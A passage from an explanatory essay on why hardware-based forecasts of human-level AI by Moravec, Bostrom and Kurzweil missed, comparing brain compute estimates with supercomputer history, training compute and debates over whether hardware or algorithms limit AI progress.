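# Why Brain-Level Computing Power Did Not Bring Human-Level AI on Schedule, and What Limits AI Now

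## The forecasts from brain-level hardware, and what happened to them

From the 1970s to the 2000s, a few researchers tried to predict when human-level artificial intelligence (AI) would arrive by looking at the speed of computers. They estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, plotted how fast computers were improving, and read off the year in which computers would match the brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this several times from 1974 on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did it in the late 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

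The fastest supercomputer passed Moravec's best-known estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005. Human-level AI did not arrive then or in the years just after, and people still disagree about why. Some think AI researchers never got to use the fast machines. Others think the researchers lacked the algorithms and data to make much progress even with more hardware. The answer affects what we should expect to limit AI now.

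### Units, and two kinds of delay

Computing speed is measured in several units. An operation is one elementary step, and "ops" means operations per second. MIPS means a million instructions per second. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point; a teraflop machine performs 10¹² of them a second, a petaflop machine 10¹⁵ and an exaflop machine 10¹⁸. The units do not convert exactly. Katja Grace (2015), of the forecasting project AI Impacts, used an empirical rule of thumb to convert Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second into about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. A factor of three matters little here, since estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a thousand or more.

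Brain-equivalent hardware, or compute parity, means a machine that performs as many operations per second as some estimate gives for the brain. The term refers to running compute, the computing a finished AI system needs to do its work. Training compute, the total needed to create the system, is far larger. If the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second and a person takes twenty years to grow up, the brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in that time. A machine that only matched the brain's speed would need the same twenty years to train, even if it learned as efficiently as a child. A machine a thousand times faster would need about a week.

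In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected big computers at the factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power that fits in a robot, to do the learning and pass the result to cheap copies. But he and the other forecasters based their arrival dates only on the computing power needed to run the AI, leaving out the power needed to train it.

The brain forecasts were about capability, and a delay in capability is easy to confuse with a delay in adoption. The capability lag is the time between sufficient hardware and AI systems that can do the work, as when a laboratory owns a fast enough computer but cannot get it to do the job. The adoption lag is the time between a working technology and its effect on economic output, as when a factory buys a working robot and spends ten years rearranging the floor around it.

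### Counting the brain's operations

Moravec started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists had a fairly good idea what it computes. A human retina has about 100 million neurons, and about a million output fibres run from it to the brain. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten such images a second. Robot vision programs of the time did a comparable job, and they needed about 100 computer instructions for each edge or movement they found. So:

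1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the brain, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.

The multiplier is the weakest part of this estimate. Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the mid-1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ ops. For the 1998 figure he scaled by volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. His first estimate, in 1974, compared switching events in nerves with switching in circuits and came to about 10¹². The estimate rose tenfold twice in 24 years, each time because he changed the method.

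Replies to the 1998 essay also questioned the scaling from retina to brain. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside the economist Robin Hanson (1998), pointed out that by neuron count the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times the size of the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten to a hundred times too small. But a smaller multiplier lowers the estimate, to between 10¹² and 10¹³ ops, so by this argument Moravec's figure would be too large. Sandberg's other calculation does support a higher figure. He assumed that the cortex has about 10⁸ columns of neurons, that each column is linked to about 1% of the others, and that each link carries 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, that makes 10¹⁶ ops, a hundred times Moravec's number.

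Moravec replied that volume is the better guide because evolution can build one big neuron as easily as two small ones from the same amount of material. He acknowledged that the retina might be more tightly engineered than the rest of the brain, which would make the 10¹⁴ estimate too high, or more constrained because it must be thin and transparent, which would make the estimate too low.

Moravec also checked his estimate against chess. The specialised chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at a speed equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would fit the estimate. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a third would also have sounded plausible if Deep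 Blue had needed ten times the speed.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, kept Moravec's number as a lower bound and set beside it an upper bound that takes no shortcuts:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits a signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

Synapses are the connections between neurons. Bostrom rounded the product to 10¹⁷ ops, in effect counting one operation for each bit. He thought the true value could hardly be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain is redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

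The bounds differ by a factor of a thousand because they assume different methods. The upper bound, 10¹⁷ ops, is for simulating every neuron. The lower bound, 10¹⁴, is for replacing each group of a thousand neurons with a short program that does the same job, which requires first working out what the job is. Moravec acknowledged this, writing that his figure was for "very efficient programs". Bostrom added that unless researchers could build those efficient modules without building a whole brain first, the savings would come only after human-equivalent AI already existed. Anyone who used 10¹⁴ to argue that hardware was nearly enough was therefore assuming that somebody would know how to write the program.

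Later estimates ranged higher. In a 2008 study that Grace summarises, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating a brain would take 10¹⁸, 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP per second, depending on whether one has to copy the firing of neurons, their electrical behaviour or their chemistry. An AI that does the same work need not copy a brain in such detail, but the range shows how imprecise the word "parity" is by itself.

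### The dates

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* made the oldest forecast that people still argue about. It predicted that if computing power kept growing at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would before 2010 reach the 10¹³ ops that it said a humanlike machine needs, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes this forecast in the discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Another commenter there quotes the book as saying that an error of a factor of a thousand in the ratio of neurons to computations would move the date by only 20 years. This tolerance for error is most of the method's appeal, because when computers double in speed every year or two, even a terrible estimate of the brain's computing power gives a date in roughly the right generation.

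By 1998 Moravec had raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ operations per second but kept nearly the same date, because computing had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed. He expected computers powerful enough for humanlike robots to be available for about $1,000 in the 2020s. He knew that the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, and he expected them to pass it within about a decade. He did not expect anyone to use them for AI, because he thought people with physics problems would always outbid people trying to build an artificial person when real people could be hired so cheaply.

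Bostrom estimated when supercomputers would match the brain's computing power. The fastest machine in December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² ops. Reaching 10¹⁴ ops, his lower bound for the brain, takes about six doublings, and reaching 10¹⁷, his upper bound, takes about sixteen. Assuming a doubling every 12 or 18 months, he got 2004 to 2008 for the lower bound and 2015 to 2024 for the upper, rounding a little late. He added up to ten years before AI researchers would have machines of that class for their own experiments. For the software he relied on neuroscience, and he made what he called "a wild guess" that enough of the brain's basic principles might be known by about 2012 for engineers to imitate them.

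Kurzweil put the brain at 10¹⁶ ops and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2020. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the book's argument, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ ops in the early 2030s and a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. A machine passes that test if its conversation passes for a person's. He was explicit that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and to arrive on time because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil showed that understanding of the brain was growing fast in some sense but never measured how much of it was needed, so his argument doesn't support a particular date.

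| Forecast | Brain estimate (ops) | Hardware date | Software or AI date | When the hardware came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million machine before 2010 | None for this machine | 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 machine by 2030 | Human equivalence in 40 years, so about 2028 | 2022 at the latest |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 machine in the 2020s | AI keeps pace with affordable hardware | Between about 2022 and 2024 |
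| Bostrom, 1998, lower bound | 10¹⁴ | Fastest supercomputer 2004–2008; AI laboratories up to ten years later | Enough neuroscience by about 2012 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper bound | 10¹⁷ | Fastest supercomputer 2015–2024 | Enough neuroscience by about 2012 | 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 machine around 2020 | Turing test by 2029 | Not by 2022, by a factor of about 200 |

### When the hardware came

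The supercomputer dates are easy to check because the TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest machines twice a year since the 1990s. It ranks them by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving large systems of linear equations. The list includes only machines whose owners submit a score, so an unlisted machine may have reached a given speed earlier than the list shows.

Japan's Earth Simulator, at 35.86 teraflops, topped five supercomputer lists in a row until November 2004, according to InternetNews' *IBM Grabs Top 3 on Supercomputing List*. That puts the first supercomputer above 10¹³ operations per second in 2002. In his post, Yudkowsky says Moravec "just about nailed" the arrival of such machines, but he dates it to 2008, six years too late.

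The price condition was met almost as soon. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer from 1,100 Apple desktop computers, which TOP500 lists at 10.28 teraflops, third in the world that November. The trade magazine GCN (2004) reported that the team spent $5.2 million, when machines near the top of the list typically cost $25 million to $200 million. Moravec's $10 million machine had therefore arrived at about half the price and more than six years early. He remarked in his retrospective that machines of this class existed but were not available for robotics work.

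Blue Gene/L was the first machine to pass 10¹⁴ floating-point operations per second, or 100 teraflops. IBM built it with the US Department of Energy for Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. It ran at 136.8 teraflops in June 2005, according to a news report from that month, *TOP500* (2005). By the end of the year it had doubled in size and reached 280.6 teraflops, and TOP500's *November 2005* (2005) listed no other system that had reached 100. The trade press was already comparing it with the brain, and eWeek reported that it ran nearly three times as fast as the average person's.

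Supercomputers took another thirteen years to reach Bostrom's upper bound of 10¹⁷ operations per second. China's Sunway TaihuLight came close in June 2016 with 93 petaflops. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed the bound in 2018 with 122.3 petaflops (TOP500, 2018), a little before the middle of Bostrom's window. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) puts the November 2026 leader, China's LineShine, at 2.198 exaflops, which is 22 times Bostrom's upper bound and about 22,000 times Moravec's estimate.

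Checking the $1,000 dates requires chip prices instead. The standard series comes from the research group Epoch AI and covers graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) explains that the series counts 32-bit arithmetic and uses 2024 dollars. A chart that Steven Ponce drew from the same data shows that the best chip of 2008 delivered about 500 million FLOP per second for each dollar, and the best chip of 2022 over 50 billion. This hundredfold gain in fourteen years works out to a doubling about every 2.1 years.

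At 2022 prices, $1,000 worth of chip performs about 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. This is five times Moravec's 1988 requirement, eight years ahead of his date. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, the 2022 chip was one doubling short of his 1998 requirement, which at the usual pace would be met in about 2024. By Grace's conversion, the chip had already passed it. A chip is only part of a computer, so the real dates are somewhat later, but they probably still fall in the 2020s. Moravec had lost some confidence by 2009, when he thought the fall in costs had slowed and estimated that it would take another 20 to 30 years. Grace checked prices in 2015 and found no sign of a slowdown and that they were in line with his earlier curve.

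Kurzweil's price forecast is the exception. In 2022, $1,000 bought about one two-hundredth of the 10¹⁶ operations per second he had expected around 2020. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the gap will close in the late 2030s. Some newer chips run much faster at lower precision, which narrows the gap, but probably not enough to make his date right. He missed partly because he forecast a hundred times more computing than Moravec did for the same price and about the same year.

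### What missed

The postscripts Bostrom added to his paper are the closest thing to a contemporary record of how the forecasts fared. In August 2000 he judged that hardware was slightly ahead of schedule and that software progress was harder to measure. In October 2005 he noted that Blue Gene/L, at 260 trillion operations per second, had passed Moravec's estimate, but wrote that "no dramatic breakthrough in general artificial intelligence" seemed to have occurred in recent years.

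By then he also had a new, much higher estimate. Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM, had begun to simulate a small column of the cortex, with 10,000 neurons in realistic detail, on a 22.8-teraflop machine. Simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops, still about nine times what LineShine can do.

In March 2008, Bostrom clarified that his 1998 paper had outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century, and that there was also a case against it. All things considered, he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. He did not present this as a retreat from the paper. He defined superintelligence as something much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, a higher bar than the human-level AI in the hardware estimates.

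The hardware arrived roughly when the forecasters said it would, except for Kurzweil's cheap machine, but the software did not follow soon after the first brain-scale supercomputers. Of the three forecasters, Bostrom came closest to expecting that it would. With his lower bound, ten more years for laboratories to catch up, and the neuroscience ready in 2012, his optimistic assumptions implied that the ingredients would be in place somewhere between 2012 and 2018. The hardware was in place by then, but the neuroscience was not, at least in the sense of a recipe that engineers could follow. AI instead advanced mostly through backpropagation, a training method he had expected to scale badly.

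The absence of human-level AI in 2005 rules out one strong view, that the brain runs on easy tricks and AI will arrive as soon as someone has a fast enough machine. Grace pointed out in 2015 that hardware matching Moravec's estimate cost about $3 an hour to run, less than almost any human worker in a rich country. If the estimate was right and hardware mattered far more than software, she argued, "we would already be in the robot revolution", so at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

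The uneventful years after 2005 do not settle whether the hardware estimate was too low or hardware was not the main limit. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ ops, computers matched it only in 2018, and the years before that had too little hardware. If the figure is 10²², they have not matched it yet. Grace argued that we could conclude hardware was not the overwhelming factor only if we were sure we had passed human-level hardware uneventfully, and that nobody could be that sure when estimates spanned eleven orders of magnitude. Even on Moravec's figure, Blue Gene/L had only enough compute to run a brain. It would have needed about seven years of uninterrupted work to perform the operations of one twenty-year upbringing, and it belonged to a weapons laboratory that used it for other work.

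Kurzweil's forecast had the least accurate hardware date in the table, but its software date of 2029 is still three years away and may prove roughly right.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, opened his 2021 post with a made-up conversation in which Moravec announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts". The post uses this as its first example of predicting that AI will arrive when machines match some biological quantity, a method Yudkowsky thinks never works. If the attribution is fair, Moravec's forecast was badly wrong.

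Several readers thought it was unfair. Christiano called it uncharitable and probably a misreading, since the sentence about 2010 concerns a $10 million supercomputer and Moravec seemed to expect AI between 2010 and 2030. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo went back to the book and found that it predicted human-equivalent computing on a personal computer in 40 years, which would be 2028, and machines surpassing people in every important way within 50. Replying to a nearby comment that relied on the 1998 essay, Yudkowsky said that Moravec might by then have been repairing an argument that looked worse after ten more years.

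Moravec's other writing mostly supports the critics. In his 2004 retrospective, he wrote that by the mid-1980s even a supercomputer for AI seemed unlikely, so he moved his forecast to cheap machines. He remembered the price as $10,000, but the book gives $1,000. In his 1998 exchange with Hanson, he sketched a model of 1,000 researchers, each with a workstation that doubles in power every year at the same price. Full AI arrives in year 20, when the workstation reaches 10⁸ MIPS. Supercomputers would reach that power sooner, but they play no part in the model unless someone fires most of the researchers to pay for them.

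Despite the misattribution, Yudkowsky has a point. In that model the capability lag is zero, so AI arrives in the same year as the affordable hardware, and researchers always make their discoveries on time. Moravec conceded to Hanson that in extreme cases, such as a few researchers getting a brain's worth of computing overnight, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore", but he did not expect such cases to arise.

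Grace found Moravec's price threshold hard to understand. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000. A $1,000 machine that works a 40-hour week for a few years costs 16 cents an hour, and a worker earns several hundred times that. Grace expected somebody to build one by the time it cost $1 million. At the chip prices above, $200,000 of graphics processors could perform 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 2008, not counting the cost of connecting and programming them. So even if Moravec meant cheap machines, it is unclear why he set the threshold so low.

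Moravec's 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* is a better example of a failed forecast. In it, he estimated that the computers of the day were a million times less powerful than the brain, argued that the gap could close in ten years, and suggested human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". He later said that this assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars, and that by the end of the 1970s he could see nobody was going to pay for one.

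## The case that hardware sets the pace

Nobody funded the Apollo-sized effort that Moravec wanted in 1978. By 1998 he was arguing that AI had made so little progress in its first decades because researchers lacked the money for fast computers. People who think the forecasters were basically right about hardware usually start with this argument. They add that the forecasters counted the operations needed to run a mind, when they should have counted the far larger number needed to train one.

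### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec estimated that computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. In that time, the power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS, which on his scale is about a hundredth of a housefly's.

He blamed budgets. In the 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US government kept funding AI moderately in case it succeeded, which paid for medium-sized machines. Military support fell sharply when the Vietnam War ended, and the laboratories used ageing equipment through the 1970s. Funding improved in the 1980s, but more research groups shared it, so each bought a cheaper machine.

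| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Rough price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | Mostly old equipment | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
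| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

AI researchers used nearly all of the improvement in hardware to buy cheaper computers, and more of them, instead of faster ones. Once 1 MIPS cost only $1,000, they had no reason to buy cheaper ones, and the power available to each program began to double every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

Moravec thought the results followed the hardware closely. In computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He also noticed that faster machines changed which methods worked. In the late 1980s, programs for reading printed text ran at about 10 MIPS and used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs that learned typefaces from examples took over, because they had more settings than a programmer could adjust.

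The timing fits Moravec's account, but he chose the examples, and a correlation over eight years can't show which trend caused the other. Chess is better evidence. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the lean decades because a winning program was good advertising. Chess programs climbed from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec credited a handful of good ideas, better scoring of positions, stored openings and endings, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a program could explore. So the branch of AI that kept its access to fast hardware kept improving while most of the others stalled. But looking further ahead reliably improves play in chess, and nobody has shown that a faster machine in 1975 would have improved translation or everyday reasoning in the same way.

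### The median machine or the best one

Hanson asked Moravec whose computer mattered for progress in AI. If it was the median researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing most of the researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it was the best machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec needed to give that machine's speed between 1960 and 1990, but his essay covered only typical machines. Hanson thought AI researchers had used Connection Machines, supercomputers made of thousands of small processors, before 1990.

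Moravec replied that some of the field's founders, such as John McCarthy, hadn't believed they needed more power and had taught their students the same. But he thought the main reason was cost. The few million dollars spent on AI over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, let alone paid for its upkeep. Only a handful of these machines existed, and nearly all went to laboratories designing nuclear weapons or to the National Security Agency for breaking codes. Even the national weather service had to use cheaper ones. The supercomputers that played chess did so while being tested, before their makers shipped them to the weapons laboratories.

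The figure of a few million dollars can't be right, because Moravec himself writes that the AI centres of the 1960s ran machines that cost that much each. His account of who got the supercomputers doesn't depend on that figure, though.

In 1992 he also spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, trying to get his robot mapping program to run on a model with 4,096 processors. The processors sat in a grid and communicated slowly, and his program had to keep lining up two different grids. He tried half a dozen approaches but never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation did 20, so two workstations would have matched that speed and been cheaper and far more convenient. He reported that the Connection Machines in other AI laboratories got very little use. This answers much of Hanson's question about the best machine, at least for the early 1990s. AI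 researchers could sometimes get hold of a supercomputer, but it offered little advantage for work like Moravec's.

They then argued over how far to take the idea. Moravec calculated that confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the remaining 1% would have given each remaining site a hundred times as much computing, a head start of about seven years. He added that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's logic, the confiscation would be worth doing even then, since a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would still leave each of them with more computing.

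Moravec considered a model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations reach full AI in year 20. If the funder fires half of them and spends the savings on computers, the hardware is ready in year 19. If the funder fires seven-eighths, it is ready in year 17. If only ten people remain, each with a $10 million supercomputer, it is ready in year 14. But Moravec didn't believe that ten people could make all the discoveries in time. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that if researchers could be added without limit or loss of efficiency, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

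Moravec thought hardware set the pace only as long as there were enough people to make the discoveries. By his numbers, even the most drastic concentration of resources would have moved AI forward by only six or seven years.

Poor access also explains less as computers get cheaper. By 2008 a laboratory could buy enough graphics chips to match Moravec's estimate of the brain for about $200,000, which a large research grant could cover. If hardware was still holding AI back then, the cause must have been something other than poor access to that much computing power.

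### Training takes far more than running

The forecasters' arrival dates left out the cost of learning. Over a billion seconds of life, which is about 32 years, Bostrom's two bounds for the brain come to:

10¹⁴ ops × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ operations

10¹⁷ ops × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁶ operations

At its end-of-2005 speed, Blue Gene/L could perform about 9 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so it would have needed about 11 years to reach the low figure and about 11,000 years to reach the high one.

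AI developers reached the low figure in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a look back at an earlier forecast. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed the high figure was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. xAI's next model, Grok 4, had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, going from 10²³ to 10²⁶ takes a little over four years.

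This is the strongest evidence for the hardware view. Developers crossed the whole range between 2020 and 2025, and over roughly those years language models went from writing passable paragraphs to completing work that takes a skilled person hours. Someone who had used Moravec's and Bostrom's brain estimates but counted operations over a lifetime would have expected little in 2005 and a great deal in the 2020s.

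Moravec had most of what he needed to make that forecast, but he never worked out when anyone could afford the factory computers. They were to be a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own, which would have meant 10¹⁷ operations per second. A machine of that speed performs about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, enough to train GPT-3 thirty times. The best graphics chips for such a machine would have cost about $200 million in 2008 and about $2 million by 2022, not counting the rest of the hardware. That initial cost and later drop would explain why AI laboratories could run a brain-scale program years before they could afford to train one.

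### Methods that grow with the machine

Faster computers help only if somebody has a program that can use them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general-purpose methods that can use more computing power have repeatedly ended up far ahead of other methods. He also argued that researchers keep failing to expect this.

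His explanation is about incentives. Over the few years of a research project, the available computing looks roughly fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This always helps in the short run. But over a slightly longer period computing becomes far cheaper, and the built-in knowledge makes the program more complicated and less able to use the added computing. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use more computing almost without limit.

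He gives four cases:

- Chess researchers spent years on programs that used human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when deep search with special hardware beat Kasparov in 1997.
- In Go, the same thing happened about 20 years later, with the addition that the program learned to judge positions by playing against itself.
- In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition, and statistical methods that did much more computation beat programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.
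- Early computer vision researchers had programs look for edges and simple solid shapes, and neural networks that learn their own features have since replaced them.

Twenty years earlier, Moravec had described the same change in text reading, where learning programs overtook hand-built ones as the machines got faster. So the pattern Sutton saw had been noticed before deep learning succeeded.

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" supports the hardware view less than people sometimes claim. Sutton compares methods, and his argument implies that the one that uses more computing will eventually win, but not when. Somebody still has to invent that method. The vision networks he praises have convolution built in, which means they apply the same small filter across the whole image, and that is a human idea about how images work. He also lists only successes. General methods that failed despite plenty of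 computing are harder to list because fewer people remember them.

Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, made a more quantitative argument in a comment under Yudkowsky's 2021 post. He treats AI progress as the product of computing, human research effort and time. More computing helps directly, and it also lets researchers run more experiments and makes it worthwhile to invent algorithms that need a lot of computing. Over the history of the field, computing has grown by many orders of magnitude and research labour by only a few. Shulman concluded that hardware growth accounts for more of the progress than labour growth does, and that forecasters should spend most of their effort on hardware. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* similarly calls the availability of useful compute the most important factor in AI progress.

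The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy objected that this treats labour as the same thing as algorithms. Researchers improve algorithms every year, so even a workforce that never grows ends up with much better ones. Slow growth in the number of researchers therefore doesn't show that algorithms contributed little. Shulman agreed that if computing and labour had simply risen together, nobody could separate their effects. He thought other evidence could separate them, such as running old programs on new hardware and new programs on old hardware.

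Kosoy then asked whether any amount of computing power would let a program like Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned users' sentences back into questions, compete with GPT-3. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that every algorithm improves with more computing power within a certain range, and that returns fall steeply beyond that range. If so, old and new algorithms perform about equally well on small machines, and the main benefit of a new one is that it keeps improving on larger machines. Xu would count most of that improvement as hardware progress.

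Xu's picture is plausible, and it fits both Moravec's text readers and Sutton's four cases. But its last step credits the gain to hardware, and crediting the algorithm would be just as reasonable. If a program can't use a thousand times more computing power until someone invents a new algorithm, the gain depends on both.

### Choosing the yardstick afterwards

By the low estimate, GPT-3's training used roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, yet GPT-3 was not human-level AI. The usual explanation is that the brain performs more than 10¹⁴ operations per second. People gave the same explanation when Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's number in 2005. It may be true both times, but raising the estimate each time makes it hard to test. The highest estimate for emulating a brain, 10²⁵ FLOP per second, gives a lifetime total of 10³⁴ FLOP. Even if training compute keeps growing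 fivefold a year, it will take about sixteen years to rise from 10²³ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and human-level AI that arrived at any point in that period would seem to confirm the forecasting method.

Counting a lifetime's operations also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's structure and way of learning before birth. An AI that has to discover these during training might need far more operations than a human lifetime's worth, while one with a better learning algorithm than ours might need fewer.

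Among recent models, training compute tracks ability only loosely. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more, and he uses a guess of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them. Even excluding the largest models, some that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of the compute that xAI had put into Grok 4 the year before.

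Training compute is also much easier to identify as the right quantity now than it was in 1998, so the fairest test of the idea is a forecast that used it beforehand. Ajeya Cotra made one in a 2020 report known as *Biological Anchors*. She asked how many FLOP it would take to train a human-level system and when developers would be able to afford them. Her candidate answers ranged from the computation in one human lifetime to about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, an estimate of the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Kosoy noted in 2021 that the lifetime figure was only about ten times the largest training runs of the day, but Cotra had put most of the weight on larger estimates, and her median date was in the 2050s.

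Yudkowsky expected some new approach to AI to make this kind of calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks that hasn't happened, and that Cotra was right to measure progress in training compute. He now finds her date implausibly late, and blames most of the error on her assumption that better algorithms would make each FLOP about 1.3 times as productive every year. In the later measurements he uses, the figure is about 3 times. When John Crox put those measurements into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

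## The case that algorithms and data were missing

Blue Gene/L, the supercomputer that passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power in 2005, would have needed decades to perform the operations that later trained GPT-3. Even if its owners had been willing to wait, they would not have known what program to run, and nobody had collected the data to train it. On this view, a much faster machine in 2005 would have changed very little.

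### Teraops and terabytes

Moravec's evidence that AI keeps pace with hardware came mostly from chess, image analysis, and programs that recognise speech or handwriting. Hanson objected in 1998 that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They chose fields they considered "knowledge-limited" instead, where a program's ability depends on how much it knows, and they blamed slow progress on the enormous amount of knowledge that somebody would have to encode. If they were right, faster computers wouldn't have helped them much, and Moravec's evidence came from fields where hardware mattered unusually much.

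Moravec replied that the founders of the field had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence through conscious thought. Most human competence is unconscious, he wrote, and requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Sandberg's estimate of one byte for each synapse would put that knowledge at about 100 terabytes. Hanson saw that Moravec had conceded part of the argument, and asked whether his rule that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines would also hold for acquiring the terabytes.

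Moravec never quite answered this objection. He repeated that computing power was the pacing factor under current circumstances. He also argued that engineers could build the software by trial and error, since evolution had produced natural intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, counting the failures. But each experiment was an animal's whole life, so the number offers little reassurance. He did expect bigger AI systems to need far more data gathering than anyone had attempted, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it. Most of the data eventually came from text and pictures that people put on the web, and robots contributed little.

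Wlodzislaw Duch, of Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, said that Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had emphasised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and that not much had come of it. He called speed "just one necessary condition".

The forecasters' own plans are good evidence that nobody knew what to run on a brain-scale computer. Moravec thought that programs specialised for particular situations were much better than neural networks for controlling robots. He argued that the brain has to rely on masses of slow components, whereas a computer has a fast processor that performs one step at a time. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that run on masses of processors working in parallel. If Moravec had been given a brain-scale computer in 1998, he would probably have run the wrong kind of program on it.

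### Bostrom's plan for the software

Bostrom did expect neural networks to work. A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections, called weights or parameters, change as the network learns. Backpropagation, the standard training method, compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how to change each weight.

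Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rose sharply with size. He also objected that it needs a correct answer for every output, which is rarely available in the real world. Both complaints were common. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise the method in 1986, lists them in his lecture slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets* and recalls that most of the field had given up on backpropagation by the 1990s.

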